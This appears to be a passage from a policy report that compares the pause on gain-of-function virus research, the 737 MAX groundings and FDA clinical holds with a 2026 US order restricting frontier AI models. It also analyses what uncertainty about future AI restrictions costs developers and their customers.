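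NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The number later rose to 21, and NIH eventually exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Root (2014) reported in *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* that NIH had already let some of the work restart by late December.

### Which experiments counted?

The pause covered all influenza viruses, not just the deadliest, and some researchers at first thought it might stop routine monitoring of flu strains. NIH had to send letters explaining that it did not. Other agencies decided for themselves whether the pause applied to them, according to the *Meeting Minutes* (2014) of the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisers. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had concluded that none of the CDC's projects fell under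 the pause. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch questioned that conclusion.

Some scientists also objected that they could not "reasonably anticipate" an experiment's result. Epstein replies that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on prediction. A permit to train an AI model would have to rely on prediction too.

The best-known dispute concerned bat coronavirus research that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers combined parts of different viruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice with a human protein. NIH decided that the pause did not cover this work, but it required the researchers to stop and report back if a new virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Senator Rand Paul later accused NIH of funding gain-of-function research, which the NIH official Anthony Fauci denied. Epstein points out that Paul used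 the term for any research that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it only for research that met the government's narrower definition.

NIH's condition for the Wuhan research was easier to apply than the general definition because it relied on viral growth, which the researchers could measure. But growth in a laboratory dish does not show how easily a virus will spread among people.

### From the 2017 review process to the 2026 ban

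Officials expected the pause to last 12 months, but it lasted 38. Meanwhile, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, held two public symposia through the National Academies and asked its biosecurity advisers for recommendations. On 19 December 2017, the health department ended its part of the pause and introduced a review. Senior officials would consider, among other things, whether the planned virus was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether safer methods existed and whether the benefits justified the risks.

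The department reviewed only four projects in the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety staff, however, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create an enhanced pandemic virus. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research was not being reviewed.

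In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a broader policy that ended earlier exemptions for vaccine research and disease monitoring. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

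The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the new rules, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Officials had suspended 40 projects by then, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics quoted in the report argued that tuberculosis is a poor fit for pandemic rules because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

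The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Unlike the 2014 pause, it covers all kinds of pathogens. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

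The ban applies if there is a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes. Research that "could potentially" produce one can still get funding after an independent body reviews it. Scientists might easily disagree about which category an experiment falls into. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules think the vague wording could make matters less clear. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice.

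Under the new policy, the suspended projects remained on hold until agencies issued detailed guidance and set up the review body, as NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed eight days later. One passage of the new policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, until mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027.

### Lost work and weak controls

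A week after the 2014 pause began, the flu researcher Yoshihiro Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he had stopped H5N1 experiments the government had already approved. He expected repeated pauses to slow the development of vaccines and antiviral drugs. Mark Denison, who studied coronaviruses, told the biosecurity advisers that the pause affected only a few laboratories, but affected them significantly. He was especially worried about MERS, which was causing outbreaks in the Middle East while scientists had no good animal model for testing treatments.

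The early exemptions for MERS research suggest that Denison had a point and that the pause had stopped some work officials considered urgent. Most of the 11 projects without exemptions may never have recovered. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, called them "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Nobody knows what those projects would have found, so it is harder to tell whether the public lost a vaccine or a drug as a result.

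Other scientists thought the controls were too weak. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright objected that the 2017 process did not explicitly require a project's benefits to outweigh its risks. Lipsitch called the new process a small step forward, but he believed that such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic and that reviewers should reject them. He also wanted the moratorium to cover privately funded research.

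The pause removed whatever accident risk the stopped projects would have carried, but no one can show that it prevented an accident. It also produced a formal review process, but only four reviews took place in seven years, so the process had little chance to make research safer.

### Funding conditions and the select agent programme

A condition on public money can affect research well beyond the government's own laboratories. The 2014 pause put on hold flu experiments proposed by Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also look for dangerous gain-of-function research funded by others, and report it every year. But a laboratory that takes no federal money can legally ignore the ban. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

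The select agent programme covers private laboratories too. It regulates a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, and applies to almost anyone in the United States who has them, whoever funds the work. Congress first regulated shipments of these agents in 1996, after a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by mail. It extended the rules to possession in 2002, after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists.

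A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Agriculture Department before it acquires a listed agent. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors can arrive without notice. Possessing a listed agent without registering is punishable by up to five years in prison. Officials can also suspend a registered laboratory's work. In 2007 the CDC halted all of Texas A&M University's research on listed agents after the university failed to report infections among its staff. The university later paid a $1 million penalty.

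The programme's weakness is that it relies on a list. If a scientist makes an unlisted virus more dangerous, the rules may not apply until officials add the new version. Epstein suggests listing enhanced pandemic pathogens by what they can do instead of by name, and requiring approval before anyone creates one. But he warns that a court might find such a definition too vague, because people need to know in advance what the law forbids. Vague wording is less of a legal problem in a funding condition, since a researcher who is unsure can ask the agency or do without the grant.

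### What differs for AI companies

Frontier developers get their money mainly from investors and customers, so a pause in public research grants would stop some university projects but not the largest training runs. The government could instead attach conditions to its own purchases, but a developer can refuse them and sell to other customers, as Anthropic did.

A voluntary moratorium would also be harder to sustain for AI than it was for recombinant DNA research in 1974. That research had no practical applications yet, and most researchers relied on the same few public funders. A frontier AI developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival within weeks. A pause that overran as much as the 2014 one did would outlast the commercial life of any model it covered.

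The select agent programme is a closer precedent because it applies regardless of funding. A similar law could require companies to register before they hold the weights of a dangerous model, and let officials inspect their security. It could define dangerous models by their measured abilities, because a list of named models would soon be out of date as developers release new versions every few months. If the government published the tests, companies would know in advance whether the law applied to them, though they could also game the tests more easily.

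The 2026 biology policy hardly restricts AI. Purely computational research remains eligible for federal funding, even if it designs new pathogens, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern. The ban applies only when researchers plan to make the pathogen in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

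## How do aviation and drug regulators stop a product at short notice?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of one type within hours, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a drug trial by telephone. Both agencies have permanent powers and staff who already study the products. By contrast, the officials who paused virus research in 2014 had to work out afterwards how it could resume.

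### Three ways to ground an aircraft

An airworthiness directive is a binding rule about a fault in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA must find, before issuing one, that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same design probably have or will develop it. The directive can require an inspection, a repair or a limit on use, and each flight that doesn't comply is a separate violation. An owner can propose a different fix if it is safe enough. The FAA usually takes public comments before issuing a directive but can skip this step if the fault is urgent.

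To issue an emergency order under the emergency clause of the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the FAA's head need only be "of the opinion" that an air safety emergency exists and requires immediate action. The order can take effect without notice, but the FAA must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The power extends beyond faulty aircraft. In 2025 the government used an emergency order to make airlines cut domestic flights at certain airports.

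The FAA can also suspend or revoke the certificate that a pilot, airline or manufacturer needs to operate. Under the U.S. Code, it must first investigate and decide that safety and the public interest require this. The holder can normally answer the charges beforehand, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents, puts the order on hold. In an emergency the FAA can act first. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether the emergency is real. The NTSB must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60, and it doesn't have to accept the FAA's version of the facts.

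The five-day review has helped few people. AVweb reported that none of the first 24 applicants got an order put on hold in the six months after Congress created the review in April 2000. One explanation is that the FAA mostly uses emergency orders in strong cases. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that more than three-quarters of cases begun with emergency orders ended with a certificate suspended or revoked. The NTSB may also have been reluctant to contradict the FAA about an emergency after only five days of study.

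### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Its new flight control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor was faulty, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive telling pilots how to respond. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, in an analysis that a congressional committee later published.

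An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The same day, the FAA told other regulators in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. It expected to require the new software by April. European regulators grounded the MAX on 12 March, and on 13 March Canada joined some 40 other countries that had barred it, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

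The FAA followed a few hours later. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), gave two reasons. Better satellite tracking data showed that the two flights had taken similar paths, and wreckage from the second crash showed how the aircraft had been set up just after take-off. Investigators had found a part that controls the angle of the tail in a position that would force the nose down. By then Boeing was also recommending a suspension, as FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal* reports.

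Even then, the FAA had not established a common cause. It wrote that the similarities justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". China had less evidence when it acted. Its reason was that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months.

Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. One drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but nobody finished or reviewed it because the detailed flight data had not arrived, according to an inspector general's report quoted by Airliner Watch (2023). Accounts of the report differ. West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) says senior officials overruled their staff, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says they were waiting for better data. Waiting had the same effect as overruling anyone who wanted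 to ground the aircraft at once. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual process but called that process outdated, according to CNN (2023).

No MAX crashed during those three days. The FAA's earlier decision to rely on instructions to pilots after the first crash did far more harm.

### Twenty months on the ground

The March order set no specific conditions for the aircraft's return. It would last until the FAA decided the emergency no longer required it. An airline that objected could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it could not use the NTSB's five-day review, which covers only orders against certificates.

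The software fix that the FAA had expected by April 2019 took much longer, partly because engineers found other problems. On 6 August 2020 the FAA proposed conditions for returning the aircraft to service, and after taking public comments it issued a final airworthiness directive on 18 November (FAA, 2020). Airlines had to install new software, separate some wiring and train their pilots, according to a Boeing statement carried by Aviation & Defence Universe. The new software compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Once published, the directive replaced the open-ended emergency order for US-registered aircraft already in service, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), so airlines could fly those aircraft again after meeting its requirements.

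Boeing stopped building the 737 MAX for several months in 2020. That January, it estimated its costs at more than $18 billion, including over $8 billion to compensate airlines. The faulty design accounted for much of that, since Boeing would have had to repair the aircraft even if the FAA had never grounded it.

Foreign regulators had often accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, but Canada and the European Union did their own reviews of the Boeing 737 MAX before letting it return to service in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

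A more limited grounding followed in 2024. On 5 January, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive grounding 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, but let other MAX aircraft keep flying. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and the first aircraft returned to service two days later. Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation.

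The FAA could be more precise in 2024 because it knew which part had failed and which aircraft had it. It separately capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025.

### What the FAA had left to Boeing

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check a design against the safety rules. The FAA had delegated much of this work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. According to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of the MCAS flight-control software.

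Boeing had mentioned the software in briefings but played down its importance. According to The Columbian, FAA engineers did not fully understand it until after the Lion Air crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service. The FAA issued an emergency directive within nine days of the crash, but it was relying on pilots to manage software that its engineers were still learning about.

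In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The FAA still delegates some checks to them because it would need many more engineers to do everything itself.

### The clinical hold

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA an application with its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless officials stop it, whereas an applicant for an ordinary licence would have to wait for approval.

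To stop a trial, the FDA issues a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. For an early trial, the regulations on eCFR allow a hold if:

- people would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the doctors running the trial are unqualified;
- the company's briefing for those doctors is misleading or materially incomplete;
- the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks; or
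- a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women because the drug might affect their fertility or future children.

The FDA can also put a later-stage trial on hold if its design clearly cannot answer the trial's question. Some grounds are much broader. For example, the FDA's head can stop a trial that lacks proper controls if they decide the trial would not be "in the public interest".

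According to its *IND Application Procedures*, the FDA might, for example, object to an impurity that could harm patients. It might also object to a plan to give everyone a drug at once if the drug could cause a sudden reaction, because staggering the doses would let doctors stop after the first patient became ill.

Before putting a clinical trial on hold, FDA officials must try to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. They can impose the hold by phone with a brief reason, but must send the company a written explanation within 30 days. Once the company has responded to every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it won't, a deadline that Congress wrote into law in 1997, according to the FDA (1998). The trial can resume only when the FDA says so, even if the agency misses that deadline. The company can also ask the FDA to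 reconsider.

A partial hold stops only some of the trials under an application, or only part of a trial. In January 2022, for instance, the FDA imposed a partial hold on studies that combined Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab with another drug, and lifted it in April.

### How often holds happen and how long they last

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and placed 125 of them, or about 9 per cent, on hold within the first 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

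The FDA's drug centre imposed 380 clinical holds in the 2022 fiscal year, its most in 12 years, and 121 of them were partial, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). Holds on gene and cell therapies at the FDA's biologics centre fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. These totals can include holds on trials already under way, so they are not comparable with the 2013 figure.

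There is less evidence on how long holds last, because the public usually learns about a hold from the company. One analysis covered 33 cell and gene therapy holds that companies announced between 2020 and 2022. The FDA had lifted about 80 per cent of them by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months. Including the unresolved holds would make the average longer.

Some critics think the FDA uses holds to give itself more time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that reviewers may start asking questions on the 29th day and that some trials never come off hold. Members of Congress warned the biologics centre against this practice in a letter (Office of Rep. Guthrie, 2023). The centre's head at the time attributed holds to inexperienced companies and missing information, but acknowledged that the centre's workload also contributed.

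The threat of a hold also affects companies that never receive one. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA says that companies unsure of its requirements routinely submit too much data for fear of a hold, which causes delay. In September 2026 it began accepting applications for a pilot scheme in which officials review parts of a company's submission as they become ready (FDA, 2026). This should let companies fix problems before the 30 days begin.

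Lawsuits over holds can end without a ruling, as Legion's case over the Anthropic order did. In November 2019, the biotechnology company Regenxbio sued over a hold, complaining that the FDA had given no advance warning or reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020.

### What AI oversight has and lacks

The US government has staff at CAISI and the NSA who can examine frontier models, but neither body decides whether to stop one. At the FDA, the head of the division reviewing a drug issues any clinical hold, and so could hardly say that the analysis belonged elsewhere, as Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler did of the June order. The EU's AI Office also combines testing with enforcement, but its staff is small.

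FAA engineers depended on Boeing's briefings about MCAS, and hiring more staff would not solve that problem for AI. AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, run most of the tests and, under the White House accord, will hire their own auditors, so officials could come to depend on company briefings too.

AI only partly matches aviation and drugs on incident data. Airliners carry flight recorders, and independent investigators examine the wreckage. Drug companies must promptly tell the FDA about serious and unexpected harm to patients. The operator of a hosted model can keep records at least as detailed, since every request passes through its computers, but no American agency investigates AI accidents as the NTSB investigates crashes. California's narrow reporting rule fills little of that gap. If someone runs a downloaded model privately, there may be no record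 to examine.

AI regulators also lack an agreed test for when a model is too dangerous. The FAA can compare an estimated risk with a numerical standard because it has decades of flight records. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks. The FDA's approach to early trials looks easier to adapt, because a drug that no human has taken has no safety record either. Officials can put such a trial on hold if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. An AI regulator with that power could delay a release until the developer ran a missing test, without proving that the model was dangerous. It would need to specify the tests in advance, or developers would have the same problem as drug companies that submit too much.

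Another rule for drug trials would be easy to copy for AI. Unless the FDA issues a hold, anything it tells a company about a trial is only advice. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company had no written assurance that it could refuse.

Aviation and drug regulators also make exceptions for people already using the product. The 2019 grounding let aircraft in the air finish their flights, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers to a repair base. The FDA can let patients stay on a drug during a hold if stopping would endanger them. The June order gave Anthropic's customers no notice. An AI regulator could exempt a hospital or a power company while it switched to another model.

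The June order ended sooner than most of these stops, partly because Anthropic could apply a new filter to everyone at once, whereas airlines had to modify every aircraft. But the order did not specify what the company had to fix. Anthropic also made promises about its future models, while the FDA's regulations list no ground for keeping one drug on hold until its maker makes promises about the next.

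## What does uncertainty about future restrictions cost?

A drug company can read the grounds on which the FDA may stop a trial and plan around them, but a frontier AI developer in the United States has no comparable list. The developer may therefore delay spending money it can't recover, even on a project that looks profitable on average. Economists have studied this kind of delay for decades and found signs of it in several industries, though the evidence on AI since June 2026 is much thinner.

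### Why waiting can pay

Suppose a developer is considering a project that costs 100 now, such as building a data centre and training a new model in it. The project will be worth 160 if the government leaves the model alone and 60 if the government restricts it. The developer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and expects to find out in a year which it will be. Investing now yields an average net gain of ½ × 160 + ½ × 60 − 100 = 10, so the project seems worth doing.

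But a developer that waits can see the government's decision before it spends anything. If the government leaves the model unrestricted, the developer invests and gains 60. Otherwise it keeps its money. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a half chance of gaining 60 in a year is worth ½ × 60 ÷ 1.1 today, or about 27. Waiting is worth more than investing at once because the developer avoids a possible loss of 40.

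The developer delays because the project's value is uncertain and the investment is hard to reverse, not because of the average burden of regulation. If the project were certain to be worth 110, halfway between 160 and 60, investing now would still yield 10 and waiting would yield about 9. If the value were uncertain but the developer could resell its equipment after a restriction and recover 90 of its 100 in today's money, investing now would yield 25, almost as much as waiting. AI chips keep some resale value, but the money spent on electricity and salaries for a training run can't be recovered.

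Competition can reverse the result. If a rival enters during the year's delay and cuts the good outcome from 160 to 120, waiting is worth only ½ × 20 ÷ 1.1, or about 9, and the developer invests immediately. Waiting and investing immediately are worth the same if the rival cuts the good outcome to 122. The table also shows the project's value if the government announced its decision today.

| | Invest now | Wait a year | Know the decision today |
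|---|---|---|---|
| No rival enters | 10 | 27 | 30 |
| A rival enters during the delay | 10 | 9 | 30 |

Without a rival, the developer loses only about 3 to uncertainty, because it can wait until the uncertainty is resolved. In a race it loses 20, even though it invests on schedule, because half the time it spends 100 on something worth 60. Steady investment in a competitive industry therefore doesn't show that losses from uncertainty are small.

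### Evidence from other industries

To test whether companies behave this way, researchers need a measure of policy uncertainty. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built one from ten leading American newspapers. They counted articles that mentioned uncertainty, the economy and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House", and adjusted for how much each newspaper published. Students also read 12,000 articles, and an index based on their judgements closely followed the computer-generated one.

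The researchers then compared listed companies that sell a lot to the government with those that sell little, using data on 21,636 firms from 1985 to 2012. The index more than doubled between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that made a quarter of its sales to the federal government, they estimate that this increase was associated with a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate (capital spending as a share of existing plant and equipment). That drop is about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2 per cent.

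Comparing firms in the same period helps rule out causes that affect all firms, such as a recession. Baker and colleagues also controlled for actual and forecast government purchases, since a contractor might cut investment because it expected fewer orders. They call the results suggestive of a causal effect. Most of their evidence concerns government spending, but they also found that health care and financial firms invested less when newspapers wrote more about policy uncertainty in those sectors, which is closer to the situation of AI developers.

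It is harder to establish that uncertainty causes harm across the whole economy. A rise in the index like the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 was followed by a fall of about 6 per cent in total investment. But governments often change policy because the economy is in trouble, and newspapers may write about uncertainty when they expect bad news. Adding a survey of consumer confidence to the model reduced the estimated effect on industrial production by between a third and a half.

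*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) looked more closely at which firms cut back. It used quarterly data on 10,278 American companies from 1987 to 2013 (Szudejko, *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*, 2016). When policy uncertainty doubled, investment rates fell by 8.7 per cent on average, so a firm that would have invested 4.2 per cent of its capital in a quarter would invest about 3.8 per cent. The effect grew for four or five quarters and could last for eight, and companies later made up some of the postponed spending (Purdue University, *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty*, 2017).

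The fall was larger among firms whose investments were hard to reverse, which fits the example above. This is some of the best evidence that companies were waiting for answers rather than just reacting to a weak economy. It isn't conclusive, since a firm with specialised factories may also suffer more in a recession. Gulen and Ion also used an index that Baker and colleagues developed, so any fault in how it measures uncertainty could affect both studies.

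Capital investment fell by 32 per cent during the financial crisis of 2007–09, and Gulen and Ion attribute up to about a third of that fall to policy uncertainty. Gulen told Purdue University that uncertainty about regulators' decisions can do as much damage as a wrong decision. Their study can't support that comparison because it didn't measure the damage from wrong decisions.

In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) studied the FDA's approval of high-risk medical devices such as heart stents, a closer parallel to AI oversight. The data covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to the trade publication OrthoStreams (*What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?*, 2015). The first device of its kind spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in review than those that followed. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs at least 7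 per cent of the total expense of bringing a new device to market.

Stern found that approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel a device was and depended more on whether the FDA had published what evidence it wanted. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA issued guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. Before the guidance, companies had not known which data to collect and officials had not known how to judge the results.

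This before-and-after comparison is better evidence of causation than the gap between first and later devices. But it covers only nine devices, and the FDA chose when to publish. If it issued guidance only once it had enough experience to review a device quickly, that experience may explain part of the improvement. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to go first. The cost of regulatory delay could explain this, but so could the general difficulty of financing a new kind of product.

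The developer of the first AI model with a new dangerous ability would probably face the same disadvantage. It would have to wait while officials worked out how to test the model, and the next developer would benefit from the answer.

### Should officials bind themselves in advance?

One way to reduce uncertainty is to commit officials to a rule. The best-known argument for doing so is in Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which showed that officials who choose the best policy at each moment can end up with a worse result than officials who committed to a rule in advance. This can happen even if the officials mean well and know exactly what their decisions will do, so the argument doesn't depend on uncertainty.

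One of their examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build houses. The government could say it will never pay for dams there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so they build anyway and the government pays. Patents raise a similar problem. After someone has invented a product, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but a government that did this regularly would get fewer inventions.

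The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of companies, and S the total benefit to society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how companies respond. By the time the government chooses π₂, companies have already made their first decision, so officials treat x₁ as fixed and choose the policy at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

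But companies chose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ would be. A government planning in advance would therefore add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The part before the brackets measures how much companies' early decisions depend on the policy they expect later. The part inside the brackets measures how much a change in those decisions is worth to society. If neither part is zero, the policy that looks best in the second period differs from the one the government should have committed to.

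An AI developer may have to decide whether to train a model before it knows the terms on which officials will allow its release. Once it has paid for training, it will accept quite burdensome terms rather than lose the model, as Anthropic's promises about future models suggest. If developers expect such demands, they have less reason to invest.

As in the flood plain example, an AI developer might hurry to make hospitals and power companies dependent on its model, hoping that officials would then be unwilling to switch it off. A government may therefore need to commit to imposing restrictions in some cases as well as to holding back in others.

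The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a binding rule can set different responses to different circumstances, as long as officials fix them in advance. One example is the rule that would suspend the fictional Heron for passing a listed test. But Kydland and Prescott's argument is of little use for a danger that nobody has thought to list.

### Precise rules and vague standards

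Legal scholars describe a related choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know in advance exactly what it forbids, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) analyses the choice partly as a question of who has to work out what the law should require, and when. For a rule, the government does this work once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, each company has to predict what will be required of it, and officials or courts have to decide every disputed case.

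Rules are better value for situations that come up often, and standards for situations that are rare or very different from each other. For example, if a regulator could develop a precise test of dangerous hacking ability for $10 million, and developers would otherwise spend $1 million on each release trying to predict what officials will accept, the test would pay for itself after ten releases. If models changed so quickly that the test was useless after six releases, a standard would have cost less overall.

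A vague standard can also make companies either too careful or not careful enough, as Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in a 1986 article. Suppose six months of safety testing is the right amount for a new model, each month costs the developer 10, and the penalty for testing too little is 100.

- If the law clearly requires six months, the developer tests for six, because paying 60 is better than paying 100.
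- If officials are equally likely to demand five, six or seven months, the developer tests for seven. The last month costs 10 but removes a one-in-three chance of the penalty, which is worth about 33.
- If officials are equally likely to demand any whole number of months from one to eleven, the developer doesn't test at all. Each month still costs 10 but reduces the expected penalty by only about 9.

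The average demand is six months in all three cases. Vagueness gives a careless company some chance of escaping punishment, which weakens its reason to take care. But it also means that a little more care makes punishment a little less likely, which can lead a company to take more care than the law requires. The second effect tends to be larger when officials are fairly predictable. Drug companies that send the FDA more data than it wants, for fear of a clinical hold, may be an example. Too much care also makes patients or customers wait longer for useful products.

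Some uncertainty can still be valuable, because it makes thresholds and tests harder to game. Specific rules also become obsolete, as the limits on encryption key length did. A general standard lets officials see what companies do and what safeguards cost before they set a specific requirement.

But developers can game standards too. If officials set requirements according to what looks affordable, a developer has a reason to make a safeguard look expensive. Preventing gaming doesn't require keeping everything uncertain. Tax authorities publish tax rates but keep their audit targets secret, and an AI regulator could likewise publish its pass mark while keeping its test questions secret.

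The risk that a rule will miss a new danger is a better reason for discretion. The models above can show what discretion costs, but not how often such a danger will appear.

### What customers and competitors did after the June order

The June 2026 order most directly affected Anthropic's customers. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey (2026), reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the two models without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. Some companies had built the models into their daily operations, and their work stopped partway through. Ordinary continuity plans had not covered the case of a supplier that was still operating but could not fix the problem because it had to obey a government order.

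Compliance Week lists how quickly a model can disappear among the things compliance staff need to consider. A careful customer might now pay for a second supplier or keep a downloadable model in reserve. These precautions cost money even if no government issues such an order again. There is no reliable total for that cost or for what customers lost in June, and no public count of customers who left Anthropic for good.

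American competitors were poorly placed to benefit, because the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before the order ended. The risk consultancy RANE reports that OpenAI agreed but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a formal process to replace one-off decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Industry representatives also said they were reluctant to press the White House for answers, in case it responded with export controls. If so, public complaints probably understate companies' worries.

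Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the government had caused an "almost complete moratorium on new releases" and that this would soon hurt companies' revenue. The warning was fair in late June, but Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and officials reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release the same month.

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and it planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The order is very unlikely to have caused the release, because a model of that size takes months to train. But the release helps show how good a substitute customers worried about restrictions could get. British and American government testers tried K3 and leading closed models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the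 best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance. Even so, a security team that replaced an American model with K3 would probably have lost some capability. The results are weak evidence about other work, such as drafting contracts, for which a cheaper model may be good enough.

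### Allied governments and the search for alternatives

Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that the idea that countries need "tech sovereignty", to avoid relying on American companies, was prominent at the G7 summit that same month. But the leaders also knew that they could not ignore the best models. Lutnick, who had signed the order, led talks there about widening access to advanced models.

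Cooperation between governments continued in at least one area, since British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July.

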